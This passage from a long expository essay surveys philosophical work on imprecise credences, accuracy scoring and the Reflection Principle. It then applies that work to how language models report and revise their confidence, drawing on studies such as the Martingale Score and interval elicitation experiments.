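For every α between 0.5 and 1, some interval scores better than a credence of 0.5 however the coin lands. Among intervals centred on 0.5, the one from 1 − α to α scores best. Konek thus avoids the proofs' conclusion by letting some beliefs dominate others, even when the dominated belief is a coherent credence of 0.5. Berger and Das think this is too much to accept, because arguments from accuracy usually assume that coherent credences are never dominated.

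A model trained with this score as its reward would learn to report the same range for a fair coin as for the mystery coin. With α = 0.75, it would score better on both by reporting 0.25 to 0.75 than by reporting 0.5. Konek uses separate decision rules for starting beliefs and later ones, so this is a smaller problem for the philosophical view than for a training scheme. Still, the developer's choice of α would determine much of what looked like the model's own uncertainty.

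### Accuracy measured against chance

Carr's *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* tries to connect the width of an interval to the evidence. It measures a credence's inaccuracy by its distance from the objective chance instead of from the truth. On this proposal, an interval has both a lower inaccuracy, given by the member closest to the chance, and an upper inaccuracy, given by the member furthest from it. Similarly, someone renting a flat near a large university might care about the distance to the nearest building or to the furthest one, and neither is "the distance" to the university.

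In her example, a coin's chance of landing heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Using squared distances, the inaccuracies for these three chances are:

| Belief about heads | Lower inaccuracy | Upper inaccuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.09, 0, 0.09 | 0.09, 0, 0.09 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.36, 0.09, 0.36 |
| 0 to 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.64, 0.25, 0.64 |

Carr's rule first removes beliefs dominated on lower inaccuracy, which eliminates 0.5. It then removes beliefs dominated on upper inaccuracy by one of the remaining beliefs, which eliminates the range from 0 to 1. The range from 0.2 to 0.8 remains, as Joyce's view requires.

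The order of the two measures matters a good deal, because 0.5 would rank best if upper inaccuracy came first. If lower inaccuracy were the only measure, the interval from 0 to 1 would be acceptable for everything. Carr concedes that some such stipulations are unavoidable and that equally plausible ones would favour single numbers. She doubts that rationality ever requires intervals, and offers the proposal as the best case for those who think it does.

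Her measure also gives poor results for single facts. Suppose a witness who is 90% reliable says that a mystery coin has landed heads. Tails is still possible, so the lower end of the range stays at 0, and the testimony seems to make no difference. Carr replies that this is a problem for any view on which credences must cover all the possible chances. The same problem arises for a model's answer about a historical date, even if the model has a good record.

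Nobody can observe the chance that an individual answer is correct during training, but a developer can estimate success rates across many answers. If a model gets 90% of questions right for one customer and 70% for another, the developer could score the model's reported range against both rates. This would score the range as an estimate for a class of questions, and would require enough graded answers from each customer.

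### More than two possibilities

Schoenfield's first proof works only when there are two outcomes. With four outcomes, two beliefs can be equally accurate on one and differ in accuracy on the others without either belief dominating.

Berger and Das extend the proof by assuming that the accuracy of a whole state of belief depends only on the accuracy of its attitude to each outcome. This lets them match each interval with an equally accurate single number. They then show that some intervals are worse than single numbers, using a four-sided and a five-sided die of unknown bias. Suppose someone gives each face of both dice the range 0 to 1, and that this range is as accurate as some number c. The numbers for the first die add up to 4c and those for the second add up to 5c. These can't both equal 1, so the numbers for at least one die break the laws of probability. Joyce and others have argued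 that some coherent set of credences dominates any such numbers. If so, it also dominates the equally accurate intervals.

If c is 0.5, the squared errors for the four-sided die add up to 1 whichever face comes up. Giving each face a probability of 0.25 lowers the total to 0.75. A model scored separately on each option of a multiple-choice question would therefore learn to report 25% for each of four options, rather than an interval of 0 to 100%, when it has no information about which is correct.

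A defender of imprecise credences can object to scoring the options separately. In every member of the credal set, the probabilities of the four faces add up to 1, but the four separate ranges don't include that constraint. Berger and Das acknowledge a version of this difficulty. Under their assumption, two sets that give the same range to each outcome are equally accurate, even if one of them includes incoherent probabilities. They still think the assumption is natural, and note that Schoenfield's second proof, which they also extend to more outcomes, doesn't rely on it.

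### Telling the forecaster how the set will be used

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, attribute the impossibility to leaving out the person who will act on the forecast. They start with a forecaster who considers one report at least as good as another only if its expected score is at least as high under every probability in the forecaster's set. A proper score, under which honest reporting is best, must then give every report the same score. A set running from 0 to 1 includes certainty that the event will happen and certainty that it won't, so reporting that set must score at least as well as any other report in either case. Honest reports of narrower sets must also be best for the forecasters who hold them, but they can match the 0-to-1 report only if the score doesn't depend on the report.

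They then let the decision-maker announce a rule for combining the set, such as averaging its members or assuming the worst, and pay the forecaster a share of the resulting gains. Honest reporting now does as well as any other strategy, but some dishonest reports do equally well. For example, if the decision-maker averages the two ends, reporting 0.6 to 0.8 leads to the same decision and payment as reporting 0.7. They prove that every announced rule that respects unanimous preferences among the set's members has this kind of problem.

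Their solution is to choose the rule at random after the report, and tell the forecaster only how likely each rule is. Suppose the decision-maker draws a weight w between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and uses

w × lower end + (1 − w) × upper end

as the forecast, with the Brier score as the payment. A forecaster whose set runs from 0.6 to 0.8 applies the same weight to its own beliefs when it works out what to expect. An honest report matches those beliefs for every w. A report of 0.7 matches them only when w is 0.5, and costs about 0.003 more on average. The honest range is uniquely best.

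This works only if the forecaster uses the decision-maker's weight, w, to settle its own indecision. Real outcomes don't change with w, so if a model is right on 70% of questions and a developer trains it with this score, its best report is 0.7 for both ends, and the interval again shrinks to a single number.

A developer with two sources of questions could avoid that by linking the weight to the data. Suppose the model is right on 60% of questions from one source and 80% from the other. If each question comes from the first source with probability w, and the scoring formula uses the same w, the model gets the lowest average loss by reporting the range 0.6 to 0.8. It would then have learned how much its accuracy varies between these two sources, but the variation may be different for a new customer. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

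### When the best score and calibration conflict

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, also think that nobody can score an imprecise forecast without knowing what it is for. They add that the score depends on a model of where the data come from. They are most interested in the case where the probabilities themselves vary, as in a series of tosses of coins with different biases, so that the range describes the data and not just someone's ignorance.

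In their scheme, the user takes the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss, and the forecast's score is the loss from that action. The forecaster tries to keep the expected score low for the least favourable probability in the data. They find that the best-scoring forecast need not be calibrated, even though good scores and calibration go together for single probabilities.

The two sources with success rates of 60% and 80% show how this can happen with the ordinary meaning of calibration. Under the Brier score, the single number with the best worst-case result is 0.6. Its expected loss is at most 0.24 on either source, but the model would be underconfident by 20 points on the easier one. A report of 0.6 to 0.8 would describe both sources correctly, but a cautious user applying the same score would still act on 0.6. Training for the best worst-case score therefore gives the model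 no reason to report the upper end.

Fröhlich and Williamson also show that a forecaster who doesn't know the user's losses may need to report a range. Suppose the success rate is between 60% and 80%, and each user plans for the worst case. One user gains a point by relying on a right answer and loses two by relying on a wrong one. The worst case for this user is 60%, so they shouldn't rely on the answer. Another user can pay £1 to inspect an answer and gains £4 if it is wrong. The worst case for this user is 80%, so they shouldn't inspect. If the forecaster told both users only 60%, the second would inspect. A model with many kinds of users therefore has more reason to report both ends of the range than one that serves a single known purpose.

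Calibration alone isn't a sufficient target. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls a series of intervals calibrated if the number of events that occur lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. If a model reports 85% to 95% for each of 200 answers, it passes with anything from 170 to 190 right answers. If it reports 0 to 100% every time, it always passes. A developer who trained for this kind of calibration would also have to reward narrow intervals and decide how large that reward should be.

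### Intervals for an error rate

The proofs concern imprecise beliefs about events that either happen or don't. An interval for an error rate can be something else, namely a summary of a precise second-order distribution, and this kind has a proper score. Suppose a model has to state a number u that its error rate on the next 10,000 chemistry questions has only a 5% chance of exceeding. If the rate turns out to be r, the penalty is

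0.95 × (r − u) if r is above u, and 0.05 × (u − r) if r is below it.

Raising the upper end, u, by one point lowers the penalty by 0.95 points if the error rate is above u and raises it by 0.05 points if the rate is below u. The expected gain and loss balance when the chance of a rate above u is 5%, so a system minimizes its expected penalty by honestly reporting the value it believes the rate has a 5% chance of exceeding. With the two weights swapped, it does best to report the value it believes the rate has a 5% chance of falling below. Together, the two values form a 90% range for the error rate.

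A developer could train a model this way on many classes of questions, with enough graded answers in each class to measure the error rate. This wouldn't help with single answers, because the error rate on one answer can only be 0 or 1. The honest 90% range is then 0 to 1 whenever the model's probability of error is between 5% and 95%.

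## The Reflection Principle and how language models fare against it

Scores compare a self-estimate with the facts. A self-estimate can also clash with the estimates that the same system expects to make later. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a norm for such cases, the Reflection Principle. A person's present credence in a claim A, given that their later credence in it will be x, should be x:

C₀(A | C₁(A) = x) = x,

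where C₀ is the present credence function and C₁ the later one.

Suppose a model is about to consult a reference book and expects to be either 95% or 20% confident of its answer afterwards. If it obeys the principle, its credence in the answer is 0.95 given the first outcome and 0.2 given the second. By the laws of probability, its present credence is then the average of the two, weighted by how likely it thinks each outcome is. In general,

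C₀(A) = Σ C₀(C₁(A) = x) × x,

so present credence equals expected later credence. A present credence of 0.7 fits only if the model gives a probability of two thirds to ending at 95%. If it thinks the two outcomes equally likely, it should already be at 57.5%. A reasoner can expect its credence to move, but the expected rises and falls have to cancel out. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

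The same-time version of the principle has C₀ in both places. Roush's recalibration rule replaced it when a reasoner had information about its own reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls one violation of it Refraction, in which a person's credence in q, given that this credence is now x, is less than x. A doctor who learns that she hasn't slept for 36 hours seems to be in that state about her latest diagnosis. But a coherent person who knows their own credences exactly can't be in it, so only the later-time version leaves room for debate.

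### The betting argument

Van Fraassen first defended the principle with bets. Suppose a person thinks it 50% likely that their credence in rain on Sunday will be 0.6 tomorrow. Given that it will be 0.6, their present credence in rain is 0.8, which violates Reflection. A bookmaker can then offer three trades, each of which the person considers fair at the time:

- Today the person pays 80p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. The bookmaker cancels the ticket and refunds the 80p if tomorrow's credence isn't 0.6.
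- Today the person also pays 10p for a ticket that pays 20p if tomorrow's credence is 0.6.
- Tomorrow, if the credence is 0.6, the bookmaker buys the rain ticket back for 60p.

The person loses 10p whatever tomorrow's credence is. If it is 0.6, they lose 20p on the rain ticket and gain 10p on the other. If it isn't, they get their 80p back and lose 10p on the other ticket.

A similar argument supports the usual Bayesian rule for learning from evidence, which is awkward because Reflection has convincing counterexamples. According to Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, some philosophers conclude that all arguments from bets made at different times are flawed, while others look for a difference between the good ones and the bad ones. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, does the latter by distinguishing bets that expose incoherence from bets that expose self-doubt. Someone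 who expects to be drunk tomorrow, and to accept bad bets then, will lose money to a bookmaker who knows this, even though their credences today may be sensible.

By 1995 van Fraassen had stopped relying on bets. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen, 1995) describes a weather forecaster who issues a forecast at 6 p.m. and updates it at 8 a.m. by rules in a manual. One evening the forecast gives a 50% chance of rain, although under the manual's rules any possible overnight data would lead to a figure below 20%. The procedure is clearly faulty, even if nobody bets against the forecaster. Van Fraassen draws a weaker norm from the case, the General Reflection Principle, which requires a person's present opinion to lie within the range spanned by the opinions they think they may come to have.

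For a person with precise credences, he derives the original principle from the weaker one. Consider a bet that is off unless the later credence in A is x. If the bet is on, it wins 1 − x if A is true and loses x if A is false. Its expected value at the later time is zero whatever happens, because it is either off or fair. The range of later expectations therefore contains only zero, so the present expectation must be zero as well:

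C₀(A and C₁(A) = x) − x × C₀(C₁(A) = x) = 0.

Dividing by the probability that the later credence will be x gives the original principle.

### When a later self deserves no deference

Ulysses knows that while he hears the Sirens, he will believe that steering towards the rocks leads to happiness, but he shouldn't believe it now. Forgetting gives a more ordinary exception, which van Fraassen takes from William Talbott. A person who has just eaten a croissant for breakfast is sure of it, but a year later they will think it unlikely that they had one on this particular day. Impairment gives another exception, as when a guest halfway through a long dinner with wine can predict that by the end they will be confident they can drive home safely.

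Van Fraassen defends the principle against all three. He holds that if drink or enchantment has taken away a person's control over their judgement, what they say no longer expresses their opinion, so the principle doesn't apply. If they keep control, he thinks they should commit now to changing their mind only for good reasons. He argues that a sensible person asked about the croissant a year later would have a view about how often they ate croissants but no opinion about that day. He treats having no opinion as a completely vague credence, which satisfies the range version.

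The first part of this defence saves the principle by narrowing what counts as a person's opinion. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, finds the move strange and simply restricts the principle to changes that the person regards as improvements, such as learning. For changes that they regard as losses, he adds a mirror image,

C₁(A | C₀(A) = x) = x,

under which the later self defers to the earlier one. Someone who finds last year's diary should trust its entry about breakfast over their present guess. The two principles can't both govern the same change unless the credence stays the same, because each self would be deferring to the other.

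The restriction matters little when a system expects only to learn. If a reasoner is sure that it will update by Bayes's rule on whichever piece of evidence turns up, its present credence is already a weighted average of the credences it might end with. The examples about Ulysses, the croissant and the dinner all involve a kind of change other than learning.

### Deferring to a rational ideal

Since a later self may be drunk or forgetful, a person might defer instead to the credence that their evidence really supports. If R(A) stands for that credence, the corresponding principle is

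C(A | R(A) = x) = x.

This version of the principle looks safer than van Fraassen's, but nobody can satisfy it while being unsure what their evidence supports. Dorst shows this in *Evidence* with a panel of two people who share the same evidence. One, the "expert", has exactly the credences that the evidence supports. Imani is certain that she is the expert. Her colleague is 50% confident that Imani is the expert and 50% confident that he is.

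Let A be the claim that Imani is the expert, and suppose the colleague learns that the expert is 50% confident of A. Imani is 100% confident of A, so the expert must be the colleague, and A is false. His credence in A should drop to 0, but the principle requires it to be 0.5. Dorst proves more generally that anyone who obeys the principle must be certain that the rational credences leave no doubt about which credences are rational.

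Adam Elga's diagnosis is that the expert in such a case doesn't know that they are the expert, and whoever defers to them does. His New Rational Reflection principle therefore passes this information on. If π is a particular credence function,

C(A | π is the rational one) = π(A | π is the rational one).

In the example, the colleague has a credence of 0 in A, conditional on his credences being the rational ones. Both sides of the equation are then 0, so the conflict disappears.

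Dorst agrees that people should react to new information as they know the expert would, but thinks that this requirement alone is too weak. Someone could follow it while the expert's judgements were systematically further from the truth the more confident they were. His own principle, Trust, defers to minimum levels of confidence instead of exact ones:

C(A | R(A) ≥ t) ≥ t.

If the colleague learns that the expert is at least 50% confident of A, either of them could still be the expert, and he stays at 50%. If he learns that the expert is at least 70% confident, it must be Imani, and he goes to 100%. Trust allows both. (The full principle also has to hold after any further information.)

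The Trust principle limits how much self-doubt can accompany a high credence. If a rational person gives probability s to the claim that their credence in A should be at least t, their credence in A must be at least s × t. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to the claim that its evidence supports at least a 50% chance that its answer is wrong. It must then assign at least a 15% probability to its answer being wrong, so it can't be 90% confident in that answer.

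Trust also permits the mismatch that Sliwa and Horowitz accepted in the case of Anton, the anaesthetist who is 60% confident of dose B. He thinks the rational credence in B is either 0.6 or 0.4. If he learned that it was at least 0.6, he would know that the evidence favours B and become certain of B. Trust allows this because it requires only that he then be at least 60% confident, whereas exact deference would keep him at 60%.

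This looks like an advance for defenders of single numbers. Carr argued that unclear evidence calls for uncertainty about what to believe, and that precise credences can express it. Trust adds a rule for how that uncertainty should constrain the credence itself. But Dorst points out that Trust requires people to be sure that their evidence never supports certainty in a falsehood. It also requires that anyone who should be certain of something should be certain that they should be. Both requirements are controversial, but Dorst accepts them partly because he can prove that Trust holds exactly when a person should always prefer to use free evidence.

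### White's coin

In 2010, Roger White used the Reflection Principle to argue against imprecise credences. Topey's *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* restates the argument with two characters, Jack and Mark. Jack has a coin that Mark knows is fair. Mark has no idea whether some claim p is true, but he knows that Jack knows. Jack paints over both faces of the coin and writes "p" on one and "not p" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and Mark sees it land with "p" facing up. Mark now knows that p is true if and only if the coin landed heads.

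Suppose the probabilities for p in Mark's credal set cover every value from 0.2 to 0.8, and every member of the set assigns heads 0.5. For a member that assigns p probability x, "p" lands facing up if the coin lands heads and p is true (probability 0.5x) or if it lands tails and p is false (probability 0.5(1 − x)). These add up to 0.5, so once Mark sees "p", that member's probability for heads becomes 0.5x / 0.5 = x. If he had seen "not p" instead, it would have become 1 − x.

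| Member's credence in p | Credence in heads after "p" | Credence in heads after "not p" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Before the toss, Mark's credence in heads is exactly 0.5. Afterward it ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, whichever side lands facing up. Dilation is this widening of credence whatever the new evidence turns out to be. White objects that Mark can predict the widening. If he knows that he will rationally have the wide range after the toss, Reflection seems to require him to have it now, which would be absurd for a coin he knows to be fair.

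Mark could avoid dilation by moving his credence in p to 0.5 when the coin lands. But he would do so whichever side came up, so by Reflection his credence should have been 0.5 from the start. A precise credence in p avoids the problem. If Mark's credence in p were 0.9, his credence in heads would move to either 0.9 or 0.1, and he would consider the two equally likely beforehand.

### Whether dilation breaks the principle

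James Joyce replies that Mark is not sure to end up in any single state of belief about heads. In the table, the members that move up after "p" move down after "not p", so the two later sets are different even though they cover the same range. Each member's credence in heads averages 0.5 over the two outcomes, the same as its current credence.

Topey answers with a case about precise credences. After a party he barely remembers, Mark is 30% confident that Amanda was there, and 70% confident for each of Becky and Carl. Jill has promised to tell him tomorrow either that Amanda and Becky were both there or both absent, or that Amanda and Carl were both there or both absent. Whichever she tells him, he will be 50% confident that Amanda was there. His other beliefs will differ between the two cases, but Reflection still applies, and he should move to 50% now. Topey concludes that differences in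 Mark's other beliefs can't excuse him from following Reflection in the coin case either.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Mark's credence about Amanda breaks the averaging rule, because it is 30% and he is certain it will rise to 50%. In the coin case, every member of his credal set obeys the rule, and there is a violation only if the range itself is treated as the credence that must stay the same.

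Topey also argues that Joyce's reply has an implausible consequence. When "p" lands facing up, Mark's attitude to heads becomes the same as his attitude to p, and when "not p" does, it becomes the same as his attitude to not-p. If these two attitudes to heads differ, Mark must already have had different attitudes to p and not-p, although he knew nothing about either. A defender of credal sets could accept this. The probability functions in the set that give p a high probability give not-p a low one, so Mark's attitudes to the two claims differ even though he favours neither.

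Van Fraassen's weaker norm, the General Reflection Principle, avoids the problem more simply. It requires only that Mark's credence before the toss lie within the range spanned by his later opinions, and 0.5 lies between 0.2 and 0.8. But the norm is very permissive. By itself it would also allow him an initial credence of 0.75 in heads, which only his knowledge that the coin is fair rules out.

Spohn suggests a stricter version of Reflection for intervals, which would support White's position. It says that a person's interval for A, given that their later interval will be I, should be I. Mark is certain of his later interval, so he would have to adopt it before the toss. Schoenfield argued in 2012 that Reflection does require precise credences, and she took this as a reason to reject Reflection because she thought other arguments supported imprecise ones. Fischer (2025), in *Time-slice Bayesianism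 as a potential solution to the problem of dilation*, proposes to reduce the conflict with a form of "time-slice" Bayesianism, on which a person's credences at each moment depend on their evidence at that moment and not on their earlier credences. Reflection is then no longer a basic rule. On balance, the coin example makes it harder to hold both imprecise credences and a strict form of Reflection, but it doesn't show that the members of a credal set are updated badly.

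Dilation can happen to ordinary self-estimates too. One example is the system that gets each of two steps right 90% of the time, when nobody knows whether its failures occur together. The probability that both steps are right is between 80% and 90%. If someone checks the first step and finds it right, the probability that the second is right is between about 89% (0.8/0.9) and 100%. If the first step is wrong, that probability is anywhere between 0 and 100%. Either result widens the system's 90% estimate for the second step into a range.

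This seems a fair description of the evidence, since the check is clearly relevant but nobody knows how relevant. A system with precise credences would have to estimate how the failures are related. If it put the probability that both steps are right at 85%, the check would move its credence to about 94% or to 50%, and its expected credence would still be 90%. Oddly, though, an engineer who plans for the worst case might be better placed to act before the free check than after it.

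Widening a credence without any evidence is harder to defend. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, imagine Delia, who is 10% confident that there is intelligent life on other planets and would enjoy believing in it. Some ways of scoring intervals for accuracy give her no reason not to widen her credence from 0.1 to the range from 0 to 1, and then no reason not to narrow it to 0.9. They propose judging a credence by the guesses it permits. At 0.1, Delia must guess that there is no such life if forced to choose. With the full range she may guess either way, but guessing that there is such life is worse by the standard of her original credence. They conclude that moving from a number to a range without evidence is always irrational. Moving from a range to a number can be rational, because it only rules out guesses that the range left open.

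### A retrained model as a later self

Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. This adjusts the model's parameters to make some outputs more likely, but it doesn't ensure that the new credences equal the old ones conditional on what the examples reveal, as Bayes's rule would require. A company might fine-tune a model on conversations in which sales staff always sound certain. A model given this information beforehand could predict that its successor would state 95% where it now states 70%, but that prediction would give it no reason to raise its current estimate to 95%.

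Van Fraassen discusses a similar case, in which a scientist discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in materialism and that their own diet will have that deficiency for the next five years. He thinks the scientist should resolve to change their mind only for good reasons. A model normally has no say in its own training, so it can't follow this advice. Spohn's mirror image of the Reflection Principle fits better, since under it the retrained model would defer to the earlier version wherever training had made it worse.

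Other kinds of training can give a model grounds to defer to its successor. When Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on its own graded answers, its calibration improved greatly on new questions of the same type, but much less on questions that commonly mislead people. Given these results, the original model would have good grounds to defer to the trained model's confidence on the familiar type of question, and weaker grounds on the misleading ones. Those grounds come from the trained model's measured record, so they would apply equally to an unrelated model with the same record.

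A stronger form of self-trust is possible in theory. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes for longer. It treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. They prove that the algorithm's present probability for a statement comes to match its expectation of its own later probability. They also prove that its present probability, conditional on its later probability being above p, is at least about p.

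Like Trust, this second result concerns a minimum level of confidence. Both are approximate and hold in the long run. Exact deference would have trouble with statements that refer to the algorithm itself, such as one that is true only if the algorithm now gives it a probability below 0.5. The algorithm is far too slow to use in practice, and nobody has proved anything comparable for language models, so researchers have to test those models by experiment.

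### The Martingale Score

If present credence equals expected later credence, and the expectations are accurate, a reasoner's starting credence shouldn't help anyone predict which way it will move. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models meet this standard as they reason. For each question they recorded a belief b before some reasoning and the change Δb after it, and fitted a straight line across the questions:

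Δb = β₁ × b + β₀ + error.

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. A positive slope means the model tends to move further in the direction it already leaned, which the researchers call belief entrenchment.

The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The questions came from prediction platforms, an online forum where people invite others to change their minds, and reviews of scientific papers that the models had to accept or reject. Each model answered with no special instructions, with instructions to think critically, and with instructions to favour its first view. With chain-of-thought reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, question source and instructions.

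The average slope for one step of reasoning was 0.037 on forecasting questions, 0.086 on paper reviews and 0.103 on the forum's questions. A slope of 0.037 means that if a model starts one question at 90% and another at 40%, its belief about the first will on average move up by nearly two percentage points more in one step than its belief about the second. This effect can build up over many steps. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative, and none differed significantly from zero.

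A separate model, GPT-4o, estimated the beliefs in these regressions by reading each stretch of reasoning and rating the belief it expressed from 0 to 1; the tested models didn't report their own beliefs. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people, who each rated about 20 problems. Random errors in the ratings are unlikely to have produced the positive slopes, because rating a starting belief too high makes the measured change too low, which pushes the slope down. A systematic error is a bigger worry. If GPT-4o rates a long argument as expressing more conviction than a short opening statement of the same view, its ratings will spread out as the text grows, even if the tested model's belief stays the same. People may well make the same error, so their agreement with GPT-4o doesn't rule it out.

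Even with perfect ratings, a positive slope wouldn't show that a model violates Reflection, because the principle concerns the model's own expectations, while the regression shows what an outsider could predict from many results. A model that starts at 80% on a set of questions and usually ends at 85%, without expecting to, may be coherent but miscalibrated about its own later beliefs, like Dawid's forecaster, who was wrongly certain of being calibrated. To test Reflection itself, researchers could ask a model before it reasons how confident it expects to be afterwards, and compare the answer with its starting confidence. A model that gave 70% as its current confidence and 80% as the confidence it expected after reasoning would be violating the principle.

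A standard Bayesian also has no reason to change its mind through reasoning alone, because the theory assumes it already knows every logical consequence of its evidence. He et al. mainly studied how models engage with their own reasoning, and left the search for outside evidence to future work. Logical inductors, which do learn by thinking, are therefore a closer ideal for these experiments than standard Bayesians.

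The score may still be a useful warning sign. On forecasting questions, setups with slopes further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. With chain-of-thought reasoning, the fitted Brier score was slightly below that at a slope of zero and above it at a slope of 0.04. The critical-thinking instructions barely reduced the average slope across all the experiments, from 0.075 to 0.072. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and the researchers didn't systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown.

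### Answering the same question again and again

Earlier tests looked at in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. In 2024 Fabian Falck and colleagues tested whether this kind of learning is Bayesian. Suppose a model is shown a series of coin tosses and continues it with its own predictions. If its learning is Bayesian, its probability of heads on a much later toss, averaged over many continuations, should equal its probability of heads on the next toss. Falck and colleagues found violations on artificial tasks of this kind and concluded that language models aren't Bayesian in general.

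Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had a model answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view, and recorded the probability it gave each option at every step. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the prompt included five answers the model had given independently.

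This test comes closer to Reflection than the regression does, because the model's own probabilities generate the later answers. If its average probability for option B will rise, its present probabilities already imply the rise. The drift is therefore a form of incoherence, at least in the model's predictions of its own text. It is weaker evidence about which answer the model rates as correct, because the instructions showed the format with a sample sequence of varied letters, which may have encouraged the model to vary its answers. On one set of common-sense questions, its accuracy was 50% under these instructions, compared with 78% both when it answered each question normally and when the prompt contained the five independent answers.

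Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned models to reduce the drift, by training their early probabilities to match those they would reach a few answers later. The drift fell sharply, but calibration didn't always improve. The table gives the expected calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of questions, with one or five independent answers in the prompt after fine-tuning.

| Questions | Normal answering | Fine-tuned, one answer | Fine-tuned, five answers |
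| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (TinyMMLU) | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| School science (AI2-ARC) | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method steadies a model's beliefs whether or not they are true. Once the drift is gone, the long-run probabilities from many separate runs form a kind of second-order distribution whose mean is the model's present probability. But this distribution only describes what the model will keep answering. A model that puts 97% on the same wrong option at every step has no drift, and its distribution is as narrow as it would be if the option were right.

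## Methods that give AI systems intervals, and how well they work

Engineers have several ways to get a range out of an AI system. Depending on the method, the range may cover the probability that an answer is right, the value of a numerical answer, or the grade that a piece of writing will get. One popular method produces a set of possible answers instead of a range of numbers. A few methods have a mathematical guarantee, which holds only under certain conditions.

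### Asking for two probabilities

The simplest method is to ask the model for an interval. Yang and colleagues give it a question with a list of possible answers and ask for the smallest plausible probability that each answer is correct and the largest defensible one. If the lower probabilities add up to more than 1, a program repeats the request. If a question comes without options, the model first lists possible answers.

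The researchers then score each answer by the width of its interval, and the question as a whole by one minus the sum of the lower probabilities. In their cricket example, a model that gives England and Wales a lower probability of 0.5 each would score 0 on the question, which indicates indifference. A model that gives each of them 0.1, and the other options 0, would score 0.8, which indicates ignorance.

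They also tried other prompts. One asks the model what it would pay for tickets that each pay $1 if a particular answer is correct. The prices must add up to $1, so they are ordinary single probabilities. Another asks for single probabilities in five separate runs, and the lowest and highest become the ends of a range. None of these prompts guarantees calibrated probabilities, because the model can write any numbers that pass the check on their sum.

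### Noise and ignorance in a letter puzzle

Yang and colleagues tested whether the width of an interval reflects missing knowledge by giving GPT-5-mini a puzzle in which they controlled both kinds of uncertainty. A hidden rule moves each letter of a string 13 places along the alphabet and then moves the last letter to the front, so APPLE becomes RNCCY. The model sees some solved examples and has to transform a new string. In the examples, each output letter has probability p of appearing in lower case. The model can learn the rule from more examples, but they can't help it predict which letters will be in lower case.

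The researchers first kept the number of examples at 80 and raised p from 0 to 0.5. The uncertainty implied by a single stated confidence rose roughly in line with p, while the interval's width hardly changed. They then fixed p at 0.25 and varied the number of examples. The interval narrowed as the model's error rate fell, but the uncertainty implied by the single confidence stayed high.

The second comparison may make the single number look worse than it is. The researchers ignored capitalization when they marked the answers, but the model may have taken "correct" to mean an exact match. At p = 0.25, the all-capitals version of a four-letter string has a probability of only 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32, so a model that knew the rule perfectly could reasonably have reported low confidence.

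The experiment is still good evidence that the interval's width responds to ignorance rather than noise, which no single probability can do. But it doesn't show that the model's beliefs are a set of probabilities. The model could instead be reporting the spread of a precise second-order distribution, which would also narrow as examples accumulate.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 questions from each of three sets of real questions, repeating every experiment five times. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and MAQA and AmbigQA have open-ended ones. For this test, the researchers removed questions with more than one correct answer. The table shows how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 0.5.

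| Questions and model | Single confidence | Single confidence, four answers listed | Interval | Range over five runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-5 | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.880 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemini | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.786 | 0.747 |
| MAQA, GPT-5 | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.775 |
| MAQA, Gemini | 0.689 | 0.703 | 0.730 | 0.698 |
| AmbigQA, GPT-5 | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.793 |
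| AmbigQA, Gemini | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.598 |

With GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, the interval's advantage over a single confidence is 0.003, far less than the variation between repeats (the single confidence has a standard deviation of 0.019). The advantage of 0.053 with Gemini is more convincing, but more than half of it disappears if the model first lists its four best answers and then gives a single confidence in the top one. Part of the gain may therefore come from making the model consider alternatives. Asking for an interval takes about as much compute as asking for one number, whereas the range over five runs needs five calls and did worse than a single confidence for Gemini on AmbigQA.

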